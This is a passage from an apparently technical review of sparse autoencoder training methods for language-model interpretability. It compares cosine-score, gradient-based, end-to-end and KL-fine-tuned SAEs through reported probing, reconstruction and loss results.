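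One of their own tests makes this conclusion less certain. They took an ordinary SAE trained on 50 million tokens and, without changing its weights, computed the feature scores with the cosine formula. Probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the 0.766 of an SAE trained with cosine scores, so the useful directions must already have been in the ordinary dictionary. The ordinary score may hide them because it grows with the activation's length. An activation of length 10 with a cosine of 0.4 gets an inner product of 4, and one of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 gets 5, so any threshold low enough to keep the first also keeps the second, which is a weaker match. This could also make a feature fail the test for being active on the same tokens, which would overstate how many features the ordinary SAE lacks. Changing the formula also lowered the FVE from 0.709 to 0.599, so it isn't a usable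 substitute for training with cosine scores.

Interventions using the cosine SAE also had smaller unintended effects. When Naihin and Stambler removed the 500 features most relevant to a concept, the intended effect on the logits was similar for both SAEs, at 0.44 for the ordinary one and 0.37 for the cosine one. The unintended effect was 0.30 for the ordinary SAE and 0.017 for the cosine SAE.

#### How far the gain extends

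The improvement varied widely between tasks. In a single run, accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 for recognising languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 for programming languages, but only from 0.712 to 0.715 for Amazon review categories. On review sentiment, the ordinary SAE scored 0.915, higher than the per-feature cosine SAE (0.880) and the length-restoring SAE (0.795). Length may carry information about sentiment, as Naihin and Stambler suggest, although the cosine SAE with one shared exponent scored higher than the ordinary SAE, at 0.924.

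On Gemma-2-2B the average gain was only 3.4 points. In shorter training runs on Qwen3 models, it was 5.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 11.7 at 4 billion and 9.2 at 8 billion. The advantage disappeared in deep layers of the LayerNorm models. A cosine SAE may also be less robust to activations of unfamiliar length. When Naihin and Stambler randomly rescaled activations during training, the cosine SAE's FVE dropped by 4.5% to 5.8%, compared with 1.8% to 3.4% for the ordinary SAE.

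The size of the gain also varies between training runs. In three comparisons on layer 18 with 50 million tokens and the same nominal settings, the ordinary SAE scored 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731, and the cosine SAE led by 7 to 12 points each time. The last two ordinary scores are higher than the 0.667 that the ordinary SAE reached with ten times as much data. The work appeared at a 2026 ICML workshop and doesn't cover JumpReLU or Gated SAEs. The cosine SAE's advantage looks fairly solid for Qwen3, but its exact size needs independent confirmation.

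### Choosing features by their effect on the loss

The cosine score uses what is known about normalisation in general. Olmo and colleagues instead let the particular model influence which features an SAE keeps. If $z_i$ is a feature's score and $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the language model's loss at the activation, their gradient SAE keeps the $k$ features with the largest values of

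$$z_i\left(1+\beta\,\big|d_i\cdot\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big|\right).$$

The dot product estimates how much the loss changes per unit of movement along the feature's direction. Suppose two features have scores of 2 and 1, and $\beta$ times this estimate is 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second. The values are 3 and 5, so the SAE keeps the weaker feature because the output depends on it more. The SAE then reconstructs with the original strengths, and its training loss is still the squared error.

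Because of normalisation, the gradient just before the final normalisation layer has almost no component along the activation, so a feature that points in that direction gets almost no bonus. This holds less exactly earlier in the model. The squared-error loss still penalises a reconstruction of the wrong length.

In GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs raised the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same number of active features. At 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAEs' features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The largest difference was in steering, where an experimenter adds a feature's direction to the stream to change the output. On average, adding a gradient SAE feature raised the probability of its associated tokens more than five times as much as adding a TopK feature did. Human raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable.

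Olmo and colleagues point out that the gradient at an activation may not predict the effect of a larger change if the model has a plateau around that activation. The gradient also depends on the token that came next, so an SAE that uses the gradient to choose features receives some information about that token. This might account for part of the lower loss.

### Training on the model's output

During training, an end-to-end SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, and the frozen language model runs to the end. The loss is the KL divergence between the original and resulting predictions, plus an L1 penalty on the feature strengths. An error in the reconstruction's length therefore increases the loss only to the extent that it changes the model's output. The downstream version adds to this loss the squared error between the original and altered residual streams at every later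 layer.

In tests on GPT-2 small, both versions raised the cross-entropy loss by less than 45% as much as an ordinary L1-trained SAE with the same number of active features. At layer 6, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active features per token to keep the increase to 0.145, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28. Training the two versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

The reconstructions became extremely short. For SAEs with similar increases in loss, these were the average lengths as a share of the original, leaving out the first position:

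| SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| End-to-end | 67% | 31% | 15% |
| End-to-end with downstream errors | 74% | 56% | 32% |

The end-to-end SAEs' reconstructions fall far further short of the original activations' length than those of ordinary SAEs, yet they do no more damage to the model's predictions. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* attributes the short reconstructions to LayerNorm, which can restore the scale before each sublayer. The sparsity penalty is lower for shorter vectors, and the KL divergence does little to prevent them, much as the formulas imply for a post-normalisation loss with an L1 penalty.

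### Matching the output by another route

Such short reconstructions must differ from the original activations in more than length. Suppose a splice shortened the stream to 15% of its length without changing its direction, and later blocks added an orthogonal output half as long as the original stream. By the earlier formula, the total would turn by 47 degrees. At layer 10, however, the end-to-end SAE raised the loss by only 0.13. Either the SAE discards parts of the stream that the output hardly uses, or its reconstructions make later layers compensate.

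The direction in which activations vary most at layer 10 is an example of the first possibility. The downstream SAE reconstructed the component along this direction poorly, except at the first position. An ordinary SAE reconstructed it faithfully and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from the direction, while the downstream SAE had two such features. Replacing the component with its value from another token gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, which shows that its exact value matters little. Because the replacement kept the component at a typical size, the result doesn't show that the model would work as well without it.

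The main objection to training on outputs is the second possibility, that a reconstruction could produce the right prediction by using later layers in a way that the original activation doesn't. The purely end-to-end SAEs gave some support to this worry, because their errors at later layers were much larger than those of ordinary SAEs, even though their final predictions were about as accurate. Normalising the activations before the comparison narrowed the difference considerably but didn't remove it, so length was only part of the problem. Two training runs also learned quite different features, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output.

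Adding the downstream errors to the loss brought later activations about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and separate runs then found similar features. This loss compares unnormalised streams, so it also penalises missing length at later layers, which probably explains why the reconstructions lost less length.

To test whether features trained for the output affect it more strongly, Lee and Heimersheim used their experiment of adding inactive features to the stream, with SAEs that have about 30 active features per token. Features from the purely end-to-end SAE had the least effect. Features from the ordinary SAE had the most effect when the additions were small, but those from the downstream SAE caught up when the additions were larger. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end features are spread more evenly over all directions, including many to which the model hardly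 responds. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to end-to-end features, because an end-to-end SAE explains more of the model's behaviour with the same number of features.

### A short fine-tuning at the end

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained most of the benefit at a much lower cost. He trained TopK and ReLU SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The loss for this stage is

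$$\tfrac12\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL divergence}},$$

with $\alpha$ recalculated for each batch. The two terms then have equal size, and their average equals the old squared error, so any sparsity penalty keeps its relative weight. The squared error also continues to hold the reconstruction's length near the original, which purely end-to-end training doesn't do.

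The fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the increase in cross-entropy caused by splicing in the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full training on both losses at 40, 80 and 160 active features, in about half the time, but did worse at 20. Training small adapters in the language model while leaving the SAE fixed also reduced the increase, and combining the two methods helped little more. Karvonen infers that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE, which restricts the correction to two dimensions, gave more than half of the benefit.

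He doesn't identify that error. It may lie in a few directions that the SAE consistently reconstructs badly, since a low-rank correction could restore them. Those directions would belong to the linear part of the error that Engels and colleagues found. An error in length alone is unlikely, since restoring the length didn't help in GPT-2 small.

As before, SAEs that performed better when spliced into the model didn't always have better features. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning improved single-feature probing and the ability to change one attribute of a subject, such as a city's location, without affecting others, but it made the SAEs worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. Keeping the squared error in the loss gives a fine-tuned SAE less freedom to match the output through a different computation. However, Karvonen's tests of features and loss don't establish how closely the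 later layers follow the original computation.
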